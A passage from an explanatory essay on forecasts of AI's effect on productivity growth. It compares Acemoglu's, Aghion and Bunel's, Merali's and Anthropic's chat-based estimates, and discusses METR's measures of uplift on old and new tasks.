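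To estimate the saving in labour costs, they add an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers finished a task in 55.8% less time. For the customer support workers, they replace the initial gain of 14% with the gain of about 25% reached after a few months. The average of 56%, 40% and 25% is 40%. Acemoglu left out the programming experiment because its task was so narrow. AI may save a much smaller share of time on programming as a whole than on one small exercise.

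Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points their median estimate, but they got it by choosing one preferred value for each factor. Using the lowest value they consider plausible for every factor gives 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu's estimate, and using the highest gives 1.24. They also leave out two effects that they think could be large. AI could speed up research and so keep raising growth, whereas the gains from automating existing tasks would end once every firm had adopted AI. A few large technology companies could also use their control of data and computing power to keep new firms out, which would lower growth.

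National statistics do not yet favour either forecast. Carollo and colleagues find only a small effect so far, which is consistent with both Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year and a larger gain that comes later. Li finds that TFP growth adjusted for utilisation has been about 0.2 points a year higher since early 2023 than before. Even if AI caused all of that increase, it would fall between the two forecasts.

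### The 20% forecast

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) updates the formula with a new experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, some with one of 13 AI models and some without AI. Those with AI earned 81.3% more base pay per minute. Base pay was fixed at $15 per task, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Newer models helped more, and each year of progress reduced the time for a task by 8%.

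Merali projects this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade. A speedup of 1.813 divided by 0.92^5 is 2.75, which is a productivity gain of 175.1%. The forecast is then

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% = 19.9%

The middle number in Acemoglu's formula is a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A saving of 175% would mean that the work cost less than nothing. A speedup of 2.75 saves 64% of the time, and the natural logarithm of the speedup is 1.01. The table repeats the calculation with each measure and restores the profitability factor, which Merali drops on the grounds that running AI costs very little compared with professional wages.

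| Measure of the speedup | Value | AI profitable everywhere | Profitable for 50% | Profitable for 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saving | 0.64 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Logarithm | 1.01 | 11.5% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Productivity gain | 1.75 | 19.9% | 9.9% | 4.6% |

The forecast falls from 20% to 7.2%, close to Aghion and Bunel's, when it uses Acemoglu's definition of savings. The productivity gain is always the time saving multiplied by the speedup, β, so using the gain in place of the saving multiplies the total by β.

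With a labour share of 57% in both forecasts, Merali's is 28 times Acemoglu's. Dropping the profitability factor multiplies the forecast by 4.3, and changing the measure multiplies it by 2.75. The larger time saving, which reflects new evidence about what AI can do, has the smallest effect, multiplying the forecast by 2.4.

The labour in exposed tasks makes up 19.9% × 57%, or 11.3%, of the economy's costs. If AI did all of it instantly and for free, and the mix of tasks stayed the same, output would rise by 12.8%. To get 20% from a speedup of 2.75, people would have to shift a lot of their time and spending towards the tasks that AI made cheaper. That could happen, and 20% is correct if σ is 2, but Merali describes the calculation as holding the economy's task structure fixed and does not argue for so much substitution.

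Other choices in the paper make the forecast too low. A cumulative gain over ten years should depend on how good AI is at the end of that period, not in the middle. By year ten, the same trend gives a speedup of 4.2, which raises the total to 8.6% using time savings and 16.2% using logarithms. The starting point is an average over all 13 models, including the older ones. The calculation also leaves out improvements in quality, although graders scored the work 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale when people had AI.

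The experiment offers some support for Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks. On analysis and writing, AI raised base pay by 83 cents a minute. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the increase was 18 cents and not statistically distinguishable from zero. But participants used a chatbot with limited access to tools, so the results provide little evidence about AI agents that can operate the software themselves.

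### From TFP to labour productivity

All three calculations produce a gain in TFP. Output per hour should eventually rise by more, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest.

Suppose AI raises TFP by 1%. With the same workers and equipment, firms produce 1% more. Each machine now earns more, so firms buy additional ones until their capital has grown as much as their output. If capital receives 36% of national income, 1% more capital adds 0.36% to output. That justifies another 0.36% of capital, which adds a further 0.13%, and so on. The total converges on 1/(1 − 0.36), or 1.56%. The general rule is

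growth in labour productivity = growth in TFP ÷ labour's share of income

This labour share covers the whole economy, unlike the 53.5% or 57% in the task formula, which separates the labour cost of exposed tasks from their other costs. For the whole-economy share, Anthropic uses 64%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* describes as roughly the historical average.

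Aghion and Bunel base a second forecast on earlier technologies. Growth in output per hour accelerated in Europe in the 1920s, as electricity spread, and in the United States from the mid-1990s, as computers and the internet spread. If AI raises growth by as much, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. Their task-based estimate of 0.68 points is for TFP, so it has to be divided by 0.64 to be comparable. That gives 1.07 points of labour productivity growth, in the middle of the historical range.

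The conversion assumes that investment has had time to catch up, which may take years, and that labour's share of income stays the same. But Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income. If labour's share fell from 64% to 58%, each 1% of TFP would eventually raise output per hour by 1.72% instead of 1.56%. Investment can also grow faster than the rule assumes. The rule turns a TFP gain of 0.55% into about 0.9% more output, while Lichtenberg quotes Acemoglu's forecast for GDP as 1% to 1.5%.

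Newspapers that compare Anthropic's forecast of 1.8 points a year with Acemoglu's 0.07 are mixing two measures, because the first figure is for labour productivity and the second is for total factor productivity (TFP). Anthropic's forecast looks about 26 times as large in that comparison, but it is about 16 times as large when both are measured in TFP.

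## How did Anthropic get from chat transcripts to 1.8 points of growth a year?

Anthropic's forecast relies on Hulten's theorem, as Acemoglu's does, but takes its time savings from records of people using Claude instead of from experiments. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, added up Claude's estimates of the time saved in 100,000 chats. The total implied that US output per hour would rise by about 18% over ten years, or 1.8 percentage points a year.

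### From a chat to a speedup

The chats came from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's website for the public. For each chat, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed to do the work without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. The average job would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and an 80% saving cut that to about 17 minutes.

Both numbers are estimates. Claude inferred the user's minutes from clues in the transcript, such as the number of messages and how long the replies would take to read. The professional is hypothetical and may be much faster than the actual user. A student who asks for a cash-flow analysis, for example, might have needed a whole day to do it alone.

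Claude also matched each chat to a task in O*NET, and Tamkin and McCrory took the median time for each task. Medians limit the influence of extreme estimates, such as Claude's judgment that some programming jobs would take a person years. Most tasks showed time savings of 50% to 95%. At the upper end, users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum development that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI, which is about 25 times faster.

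### From speedups to national output

To find each task's share of working time, Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how many hours a week a typical worker in the occupation spends on the task, then scaled the estimates to add up to a full week. These shares can matter more than the number of tasks that AI helps with. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, give the example of data entry workers. Only two of these workers' nine tasks appear in Claude's chats, but one of them, entering data from source documents, takes more of their time than any other task.

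Each occupation's weight is its share of US wages, which is about 3.2% for registered nurses. Suppose one of their tasks takes 10% of their week, and the chats show that AI cuts the time it takes by 80%, making it five times as fast. That speedup adds 3.2% × 10% × ln 5, or about 0.5%, to national output per hour. Spread over ten years, that is 0.05 points a year.

Tasks missing from the chats count as zero, so restaurants, construction, retail and healthcare add little to the total. Software developers alone account for 19% of it, or about a third of a point a year.

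METR offers a way to check the total by hand. Claude's regular users bring it tasks that make up about 11% of US wages, and it makes those tasks about five times as fast:

0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177

That is a gain of about 17% or 18%, depending on rounding. Divided by ten, it gives the published 1.8 points a year.

Other accounts of the calculation use higher coverage. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) puts it at 18% to 20% of wages, with speedups of 9 to 12. The table shows the annual growth, in percentage points, that different combinations of coverage and speedup would produce.

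| Share of wages covered | Speedup of 5 | Speedup of 9 | Speedup of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 18% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Only 11% coverage with a speedup of 5 matches the published figure. With speedups of 9 to 12, coverage would have to fall to 7% or 8% to match it. In 49% of jobs, AI has been used for at least a quarter of the tasks, but that quarter is a count of tasks within an occupation, so it can't be used as a share of wages.

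Tamkin and McCrory convert the 1.8 points into TFP growth by multiplying them by a labour share of 0.6, which gives 1.08 points. The share is easy to misread as 0.64 on the web page because the footnote number 4 directly follows it.

### Can Claude judge how long work takes?

Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. A ticket is a written request to fix a bug or add a feature. The projects' developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and then recorded the actual time. Claude saw only each ticket's title and description.

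The rank correlation between estimated and actual times, which would be 1 if the estimates put every ticket in the right order, was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. That is a respectable result for Claude, since the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar work took. The gap was wider on the correlation between the logarithms of the times, which also depends on how far apart the times are. Claude scored 0.46 and the developers 0.67. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised Claude's log correlation only to 0.48 and lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

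Claude's estimates were also too high for short tickets, too low for long ones, and too high overall. If Claude makes the same mistake with chats, it probably exaggerates the savings on small jobs and understates them on large ones.

A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are right on average. If Claude doubled every estimate, the tickets would stay in the same order and the correlation wouldn't change. But the forecast depends on the size of the estimates. If the true times without AI were half of Claude's estimates, the speedup would be 2.5 instead of 5, and the forecast would fall to 1.0 point a year. Smaller errors change the forecast less because the formula uses logarithms. A true speedup of 4 would still give 1.5 points.

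The test also checks only one of the two times needed to calculate a speedup. It compares Claude's estimates with how long developers took to do the work, but doesn't check how long people spend when they work with Claude. In a second test, Claude gave similar answers when the researchers reworded the question, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but this doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

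### What happens outside the chat

A user who gets a contract summary from Claude may spend another half an hour comparing it with the contract after the transcript ends. Tamkin and McCrory asked Claude to allow for reviewing the output and for some relevant work outside the chat, such as running code, but Claude could only guess at both. They acknowledge not accounting for the work of finishing Claude's output, or for people returning to the same job in a later chat.

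If the average job needs 17 more minutes of unseen checking and correction, it takes 34 minutes instead of 17. The time saving then drops from 80% to 60%, and the growth forecast drops from 1.8 points a year to 1.0.

Randomised trials have typically found smaller time savings than those estimated from the chats. Tamkin and McCrory list results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as one trial in which AI slowed people down. Part of the difference may be that the trials tested older models. With the same 11% coverage, a saving of 40% would add 0.6 points to annual growth.

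### Which jobs people bring to a chatbot

People mostly bring Claude jobs that they expect it to do well. Suppose a secretary has ten documents to prepare, each of which takes an hour. Claude could save 80% of the time on four of them and none on the other six. If the secretary brings Claude only those four, every chat shows a saving of 80%, but the saving across all ten documents is 3.2 hours, or 32%.

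Anthropic's calculation applies the 80% to all ten. If every task followed this pattern, the forecast would be about 0.4 points a year instead of 1.8. The four-in-ten split is invented, and nobody knows the true proportion, but Tamkin and McCrory, like METR, expect selection to push the measured savings up. METR also objects to treating everything under one O*NET label as a single task.

Selection also makes progress hard to track. Appel and colleagues point out that when a better model comes out, people may bring it harder versions of the same tasks. The average time saving or success rate in the chats could then stay flat even though the model had improved.

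In a sample from November 2025, Appel and colleagues classed 46% of Claude.ai chats as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework. The productivity calculation appears to include all three. Since most chats in O*NET's education category are help with coursework, a pupil's homework question can count as evidence of how much time AI saves a teacher. This probably has a limited effect on the total, because secondary school teachers, the largest group of teachers included, contribute only about 3% of it.

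Selection can also make the forecast too low. A task may count as zero only because the people who do it have not tried Claude, or because their employers use a different AI system.

### The January revision

In January 2026, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with a million Claude.ai chats and a million records from the API, the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software. Both samples gave 1.8 points a year. The team then adjusted the estimates because Claude sometimes fails.

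Claude judged that it had completed the task in 67% of the chats and 49% of the API records. Each API record contains a single request and reply, so the user may have fixed a failure in the next exchange. For each task, Appel and colleagues multiplied the logarithm of the speedup by the success rate. This lowered the forecast to 1.2 points a year with the Claude.ai data and 1.0 with the API data.

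Claude fails more often on longer and more complex work. In the API data, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. On Claude.ai, the success rate fell only from 70% for the simplest requests to 66% for college-level ones, while the speedup rose from 9 times for high-school-level requests to 12 times for college-level ones. Complex work therefore still showed the larger gain after adjusting for failures.

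The adjustment makes sense if workers know in advance which parts of a job Claude can do and use it only for those, which is the justification Appel and colleagues give in a footnote. But people often find out by trying. A memo might take an hour by hand or 12 minutes with Claude, which succeeds 67% of the time. If the worker has to start again by hand after each failure, the average memo takes 32 minutes (12 plus a third of 60), a speedup of 1.9. Applied to 11% of wages, that speedup gives about 0.7 points of growth a year instead of 1.2.

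It is pessimistic to assume that workers start again from nothing, because a flawed draft is often worth keeping. Appel and colleagues introduce the adjustment in response to critics who say that workers must check what AI produces. But the success rate doesn't measure how long checking takes, and workers would still need to check even if the rate were perfect. Appel and colleagues also try different assumptions about how easily tasks can replace one another, which can change the forecast by as much as the success rates do.

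### The 200-chat cut-off

A larger sample contains more rare tasks. In the first study, Anthropic's privacy rules excluded any task with fewer than 15 chats, or 0.015% of the sample. Using the same minimum of 15 in a sample of a million chats includes many tasks that the first study missed, which raises the forecast to about 5 points a year.

Appel and colleagues instead dropped every task with fewer than 200 chats, or 0.02% of the sample. They say in a footnote that they chose this cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result, so their claim to "replicate" the 1.8 points is not independent confirmation. The API sample is slightly better evidence, since it gave the same figure with a cut-off chosen for different data. But the figures matched because companies used Claude for a narrower range of tasks and got larger speedups on them, and these two differences happened to cancel out.

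Moving the cut-off can nearly triple the forecast, because it determines how much of the economy AI is assumed to reach. Suppose two tasks each account for 1% of US wages, and AI makes both five times as fast. If one appears in 200 chats and the other in 199, only the first adds to forecast growth, by 0.16 points a year.

Neither extreme is convincing. Fifteen chats out of a million are weak evidence that AI could speed up a task wherever anyone does it. But a task can also be rare in the chats because few people have that job. Two hundred chats might represent heavy use among court reporters and almost none among cashiers. A cut-off adjusted for the number of workers in each occupation would be easier to defend.

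Coverage of 20% with a 12-fold speedup also gives 5.0 points a year, so Adhikari's coverage figure may include the rarer tasks. If it does, it belongs with the 5-point estimate, not the 1.8-point one.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

In TFP terms, Anthropic's original forecast is 16 times Acemoglu's. The table breaks that gap down by input, using METR's reconstruction of the Anthropic figure.

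| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI speeds up | 4.6% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Gain on that work | 27% | 161% (ln 5) | 6.0 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 60% | 1.1 |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 10.6% | 16 |

Anthropic's forecast applies AI to more than twice as much of the economy as Acemoglu's, even though it starts from a smaller share. Acemoglu assumes that employers will find AI worthwhile for only 23% of the exposed work, which leaves 4.6% of wages, and Anthropic makes no such deduction. Adhikari nevertheless attributes nearly the whole gap between the forecasts to the size of the speedups, because both supposedly start from 18% to 20% of wages.

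Adhikari describes the reasoning behind this as revealed choice, meaning that if people already use Claude for something, they must think it is worth it. That is fair for the person in the chat, but less persuasive for a firm that has not adopted AI and would have to pay for software, training and new procedures. Acemoglu's 23% is also a poor guide because it is about computer vision.

The sixfold difference in the gain has two causes. Claude's estimated time saving of 80% is three times Acemoglu's 27%. Anthropic also uses the logarithm of the speedup, while Acemoglu uses the fraction of time saved. For a speedup of 5, the logarithm is 1.61, twice the fraction of time saved, 0.8. The forecasts would differ by a factor of 8 if both used the fraction of time saved, and by a factor of about 14 if both used logarithms, which would raise Acemoglu's forecast to 0.77%.

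The two studies behind Acemoglu's 27% are less exposed to selection than the chats are. In the writing experiment, the researchers set the tasks and decided at random who could use AI. The customer support study followed a company's staged introduction of an AI assistant and measured how many problems workers resolved per hour, whether or not they used the AI's suggestions. But both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier. The chats came from newer, far more capable models, but estimates based on them are uncertain because of selection and checking. The speedup of about 1.8 in Merali's later experiment falls between Acemoglu's figure and the estimate from the chats. With 11% coverage, it would add about 0.65 points a year to labour productivity growth, or 0.4 points to TFP growth. The TFP figure is six times Acemoglu's forecast, and the labour productivity figure is a little over a third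 of Anthropic's.

### Has Anthropic updated the figure?

Anthropic does not appear to have recalculated the forecast since January 2026, but it has published more data on how people use Claude. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that almost every task in a new sample of chats had already appeared in an earlier sample. Personal use had grown from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai chats, and the average task paid slightly less in the labour market than before. People who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after adjusting for task, model and country. If practice explains this difference, savings could grow as workers gain experience, even with the same models.

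By June, the original method was becoming hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) wrote that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI, because Claude now often worked for long periods on its own. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages. The typical session in Claude Code, a tool that gives Claude more independence, contained one message from the user, and a single message gives few clues to how long the user spent on the job.

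The June report also included a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. On average, they thought AI could do a larger share of their tasks than Anthropic had observed in the usage data for their occupations. This suggests that the forecast's coverage may be too low, though heavy AI users were more likely to be in the survey.

In September, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute. They examined what would happen to the US economy by 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. They describe the modest result as only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate.

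McCrory worked on both this paper and the original study. In the inputs to this paper's substantial scenario, AI performs 12% of the economy's work by 2030, close to the 11% in METR's reconstruction. But it lowers the cost of that work by only 0.45 in logarithms, compared with 1.61 in the chats. If costs fall in line with time, 0.45 corresponds to a speedup of about 1.6 times, which is much closer to experimental results than to Claude's estimates from the transcripts.

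## Should the speedup be measured on the old tasks or the new ones?

People change what they work on once they have AI. An engineer who never used to make data dashboards may make one every week if each takes ten minutes instead of two days. If we count the work she does now, AI saves her almost two days a week. If we count the work she did before, AI saves her no time on dashboards, because she wasn't making any.

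Anthropic's forecast mixes old and new tasks. It takes its speedup from the tasks people now do with Claude and applies it to the tasks listed in O*NET, which METR treats as the work people did before AI.

### METR's three measures

In May 2026, METR defined three measures of *uplift*, its term for how much AI raises a person's productivity. Old tasks are what someone does on a typical day before AI is available. New tasks are what the same person does on a typical day afterwards, including tasks that don't involve AI.

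- *Uplift on old tasks* is the time the old tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the time the new tasks would take without AI divided by the time they take with it.
- *Uplift in value* is the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work before AI, when the person is free to switch tasks.

The fixed-mix formula gives the uplift on old tasks, which is 1.087 for the analyst with faster memos. The researcher who codes four times as fast for half of an AI-assisted day has an uplift of 2.5 on new tasks.

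METR illustrates the measures with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. She writes four documents and four pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, and each takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she produces four documents and eight pull requests.

Uplift on old tasks = 8 hours ÷ (4 × 1 + 4 × ½) hours = 8/6 = 1.33

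Uplift on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) hours ÷ 8 hours = 12/8 = 1.50

To calculate the uplift in value, METR has to assume how much the work is worth. It uses the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so the worker always does best by dividing her time equally between the two.

Uplift in value = √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) = 5.66/4 = 1.41

In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, so four hours of work produces four pull requests instead of 0.8.

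Uplift on old tasks = 8 ÷ (4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 8/4.8 = 1.67

Uplift on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) ÷ 8 = 24/8 = 3.00

Uplift in value = √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) = 4/1.79 = 2.24

| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 | +67% | +124% | +200% |

The highest and lowest measures differ by 17 percentage points at a speedup of 2, so either is a fair guide to value, but they differ by 133 points at a speedup of 5.

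### Why value lies in between

With AI, the engineer could do her old mix of four documents and four pull requests in six hours, so in eight hours she could do a third more of each. She chose to do four documents and eight pull requests instead. If she chose well, that is worth at least as much as a third more of each, so the value of her work has risen by at least a third.

Her choice before AI sets the upper limit. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours then, so she could have done two-thirds of it in a day. She chose to do four documents and four pull requests instead, so two-thirds of the new work is worth no more than the old day's work, and all of it is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old day's work.

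Cunningham and Whitfill state this for any number of tasks. Let x⁰ be the amounts of each task a person does before AI and x¹ the amounts afterwards. Each task takes t⁰ hours without AI and t¹ hours with it, and u(x) is the value of the work. If O is the uplift on old tasks and N the uplift on new tasks, then

O = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰ and N = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹

With AI, there is enough time to do O times the old work. Before AI, there was enough time to do 1/N of the new work. The person turned down both options, so

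u(x¹) ≥ u(O × x⁰) = O × u(x⁰)

u(x⁰) ≥ u(x¹/N) = u(x¹)/N

and therefore

O ≤ u(x¹)/u(x⁰) ≤ N

The equals signs in the two middle lines assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

Statisticians faced the same problem with the cost of living. When the prices of some goods fall, shoppers buy more of those goods, so statisticians must decide which basket to price. Laspeyres proposed the old basket in 1871, and Paasche proposed the new one in 1874. *The Ottawa Group after 30 years* calls the two formulas equally plausible, although they usually give different results. In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs compared both with the true cost of living, meaning the least a household must spend to stay equally well off. The Laspeyres index is never below the true figure for the old standard of living, because a household can save money by switching goods. The Paasche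 index is never above the true figure for the new standard.

If hours per task replace prices, the uplift on old tasks is 1 divided by the Laspeyres index, and the uplift on new tasks is 1 divided by the Paasche index. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) recommends taking the square root of the two indices' product when they are not too far apart. The same calculation on METR's uplifts gives √(1.33 × 1.5) = 1.41 and √(1.67 × 3) = 2.24, which are exactly the uplifts in value. They match because METR's square-root formula belongs to a family for which this average is always right. For other kinds of work, the average is an approximation, and a poor one if the two measures are far apart.

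### The area under a demand curve

The three measures can also be shown on what economists call a demand curve, which here plots how many times a person would do a task against how long it takes each time. Suppose the analyst wrote four memos a week when each took an hour, and writes ten now that each takes 12 minutes.

She saves 48 minutes on each of the four memos she would have written anyway. The fifth memo is worth less than an hour to her, since she didn't write it when it took that long, but at least 12 minutes, since she writes it now. So she gains between zero and 48 minutes from it, and likewise from each of the other five new memos.

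Counting only the four old memos gives a gain of 4 × 48 minutes, or 3.2 hours a week. Counting all ten as if each saved her 48 minutes gives 8 hours. The true gain is the area under the demand curve between 12 minutes and an hour, which falls between these two figures. If the curve is a straight line, the six extra memos add an average of 24 minutes each, which brings the total to 5.6 hours.

The logarithm's 6.4 hours is the area under one particular curve, on which she would write 20 memos. If she stops at ten, her gain is less than 6.4 hours.

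This version of the argument measures value in hours and assumes that an hour spent on something else is always worth the same to her. It does not require that doubling all her work doubles its value.

### Cadillac tasks

The wide rectangle is most misleading when someone never did a task before AI but does a lot of it now. METR calls it a *Cadillac task* if the person does it only because AI made it quick and it adds little value. The name comes from Cunningham, who compares AI to a discount that cuts the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota and leaves other prices unchanged. A Toyota driver who takes the offer gains less than the full discount, because they could have bought a Cadillac at the old price and chose not to.

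Cunningham imagines an eight-hour workday in which he spends five minutes using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand, a speedup of almost 100. Without AI, that day's work would take 15 hours 55 minutes, so the uplift on his new tasks is 1.99, or almost a doubling of productivity. If he did no such reviews before, the uplift on his old tasks is 1, meaning no gain. He thinks the real gain is far below a doubling, because AI mostly speeds up things he would not otherwise spend time on.

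He gets the same result with an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spend almost none of their income on gold, so the invention looks worthless when measured with the old spending shares. Once gold is cheap, people start buying things made of it. Suppose they now spend 1% of their income on gold. At the old price, that gold would have cost their entire income, so they would have needed about twice their income to buy all they buy now. Measured with the new shares, the invention seems to have doubled their income.

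Neither answer is credible. Cheap gold is useful, but mostly as a replacement for steel or bronze, which were already cheap. Cunningham adds that studying how people buy gold at today's price would not show what the invention is worth, since they would use gold in place of steel only after its price had collapsed. To value the invention, an economist would need to know how much gold people would buy at every price between the old one and the new one.

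Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would previously have taken months now took minutes, but they judge the gain in value modest.

New work of this kind seems to be common among programmers. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), one staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests would not exist without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time the staff member's work would have taken by hand. The speedups for the seven people in the study ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, and METR treats them as a "soft upper bound" on the true gain.

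Epoch AI, a research organisation, had AI models estimate how long each code change to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, core contributors completed more than 24 hours' worth of work, by this estimate, on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI points out that without AI the engineers would have built less, or something different.

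An academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand gets an uplift on new tasks of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if AI speeds up nothing else. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* suggests that Cadillac tasks like this one may explain the gap between individual and national gains better than measurement error does. They probably explain part of it, but even the gains in value that METR's survey respondents reported are much larger than the gains found in trials. METR had expected speed and value to differ by more than they did.

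### When the ordering fails

METR's inequalities hold for people who know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their work to produce as much value as possible. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed but don't seem to have changed which tasks they did. Suppose METR's engineer also misjudges the effect, but does change how she divides her time. With AI, a pull request takes her an hour and a quarter instead of an hour. She thinks it takes less time than before, so she moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. She now produces two documents and 4.8 pull requests a day.

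| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 ÷ (4 + 5) | 0.89 |
| Uplift on new tasks | (2 + 4.8) ÷ 8 | 0.85 |
| Uplift in value | √(2 × 4.8) ÷ 4 | 0.77 |

The uplift on new tasks is now below the uplift on old tasks, and value has fallen by more than either measure suggests.

Even people who know the true speedups may want something other than output. If the engineer keeps her old tasks and rests for the two hours AI saves her, her uplift on old tasks is 1.33 but her output hasn't changed. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) describes such leisure at work as the most direct way saved time benefits workers, and one that standard productivity statistics miss. Workers can also use the time for tasks they find more fulfilling. The ordering may then hold for what the worker values but not for what the employer values. Someone learning to use an AI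 tool may also choose tasks for practice, producing less today to produce more later.

Even when people have accurate beliefs and choose sensibly, the ordering can reverse, with lower uplift on new tasks than on old ones, if value does not scale with the amount of work. Suppose the engineer's team can use only four pull requests a day. When AI halves the time they take, she spends the two hours she saves on documents and produces four pull requests and six documents. That work would have taken 10 hours without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is 10/8, or 1.25. Her uplift on old tasks is still 1.33. The new tasks include more of the work that AI does not speed up, because her team had no use for more pull requests.

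Diewert acknowledges that the scaling assumption is not strictly justified for households. It implies that richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer people, which is false. Konüs found a weaker result that does not need this assumption. For some standard of living between the old and new ones, the true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, regardless of which is higher.

Diewert also defends the assumption that people choose well by arguing that households buy more of a good when it gets much cheaper, even if their preferences are not perfectly consistent. Workers with AI behave roughly like this. Some developers in METR's second trial said they had moved towards the kinds of task that coding agents do well. But some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. None of the three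 measures accounts for these differences unless better and worse versions count as separate tasks.

### New work that is worth a lot

If nobody did a task before AI, that shows only that the result was worth less than the time the task would have taken. Suppose AI cuts such a task from 100 hours to one. If the result is worth two hours of other work, the gain is one hour, not the 99 that the new-tasks measure counts. If the result is worth 90 hours, the gain is 89 hours, and the measure is nearly right.

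Cunningham and Whitfill have better evidence of what the personal apps are worth than the months an app used to take. Earlier tools had already made apps quicker to build, and the author who now builds them still thought they weren't worth the effort. If an app would have taken him 20 hours with those tools (an invented figure), it must have been worth less than 20 hours of his time. Each time AI makes a task quicker and it still doesn't get done, the upper limit on the task's value falls.

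Some of the new work at Anthropic looks more valuable than a personal app. Employees mentioned tests, documentation and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. About 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed small annoyances, such as badly organised code that can slow down everyone who later works with it. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. An engineer said that building and meetings that used to take a couple of weeks could become a working session of a couple of hours.

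Value can rise by more than the uplift on new tasks if the person choosing the work ignores some of its benefits. A programmer who cares only about her own project will skip a fix that would mostly help other teams. If AI makes the fix quick enough that she does it, the company may gain more than the value of the hours she would have needed without AI. And if someone could not have done a task at all without AI, the time without AI is infinite, so the uplift puts no upper limit on the rise in value.

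### How to find out

Cunningham suggests asking people to list their tasks and mark the ones they would still do without AI. It would be more informative to ask how long each task could take before they would give it up. That limit is the equivalent in hours of what the economist John Hicks called a reservation price, the lowest price at which people buy none of a product. If Cunningham would spend at most 30 minutes on his daily literature review, it is worth 30 minutes to him and takes five minutes. He gains 25 minutes a day, or about 5%, compared with 99% under the new-tasks measure.

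People may answer such questions badly, so Cunningham also proposes experiments that add a delay. Experimenters could slow down a chatbot's responses, or make programmers solve puzzles for five minutes before each task they do with AI. If people drop a task because of a five-minute delay, they were gaining less than five minutes from it. Short delays would identify the least valuable tasks but could not show whether the rest were worth an hour or a month.

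Researchers can also ask people how much money access to AI is worth to them. The median respondent to METR's survey would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. If losing AI reduced the value of someone's work by 29%, AI would be multiplying that value by 1/0.71, or about 1.4, which is at the low end of what respondents reported directly. METR considers this weak evidence because it had Claude estimate the salaries, some respondents offered more than their entire pay, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. METR suggests asking employers instead, and taking AI away from some participants for a month.

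*What is Generative AI Worth?* uses online choice experiments with representative samples of US adults. In March 2026, people needed an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only $11.40, up from $3.40, so a minority of users account for most of the value. Across 115 million adult users, that average comes to $172 billion a year, or about 1.6% of the US wage bill. The total includes personal use but leaves out what employers gain when their workers use AI, so it can't replace a measure of output.

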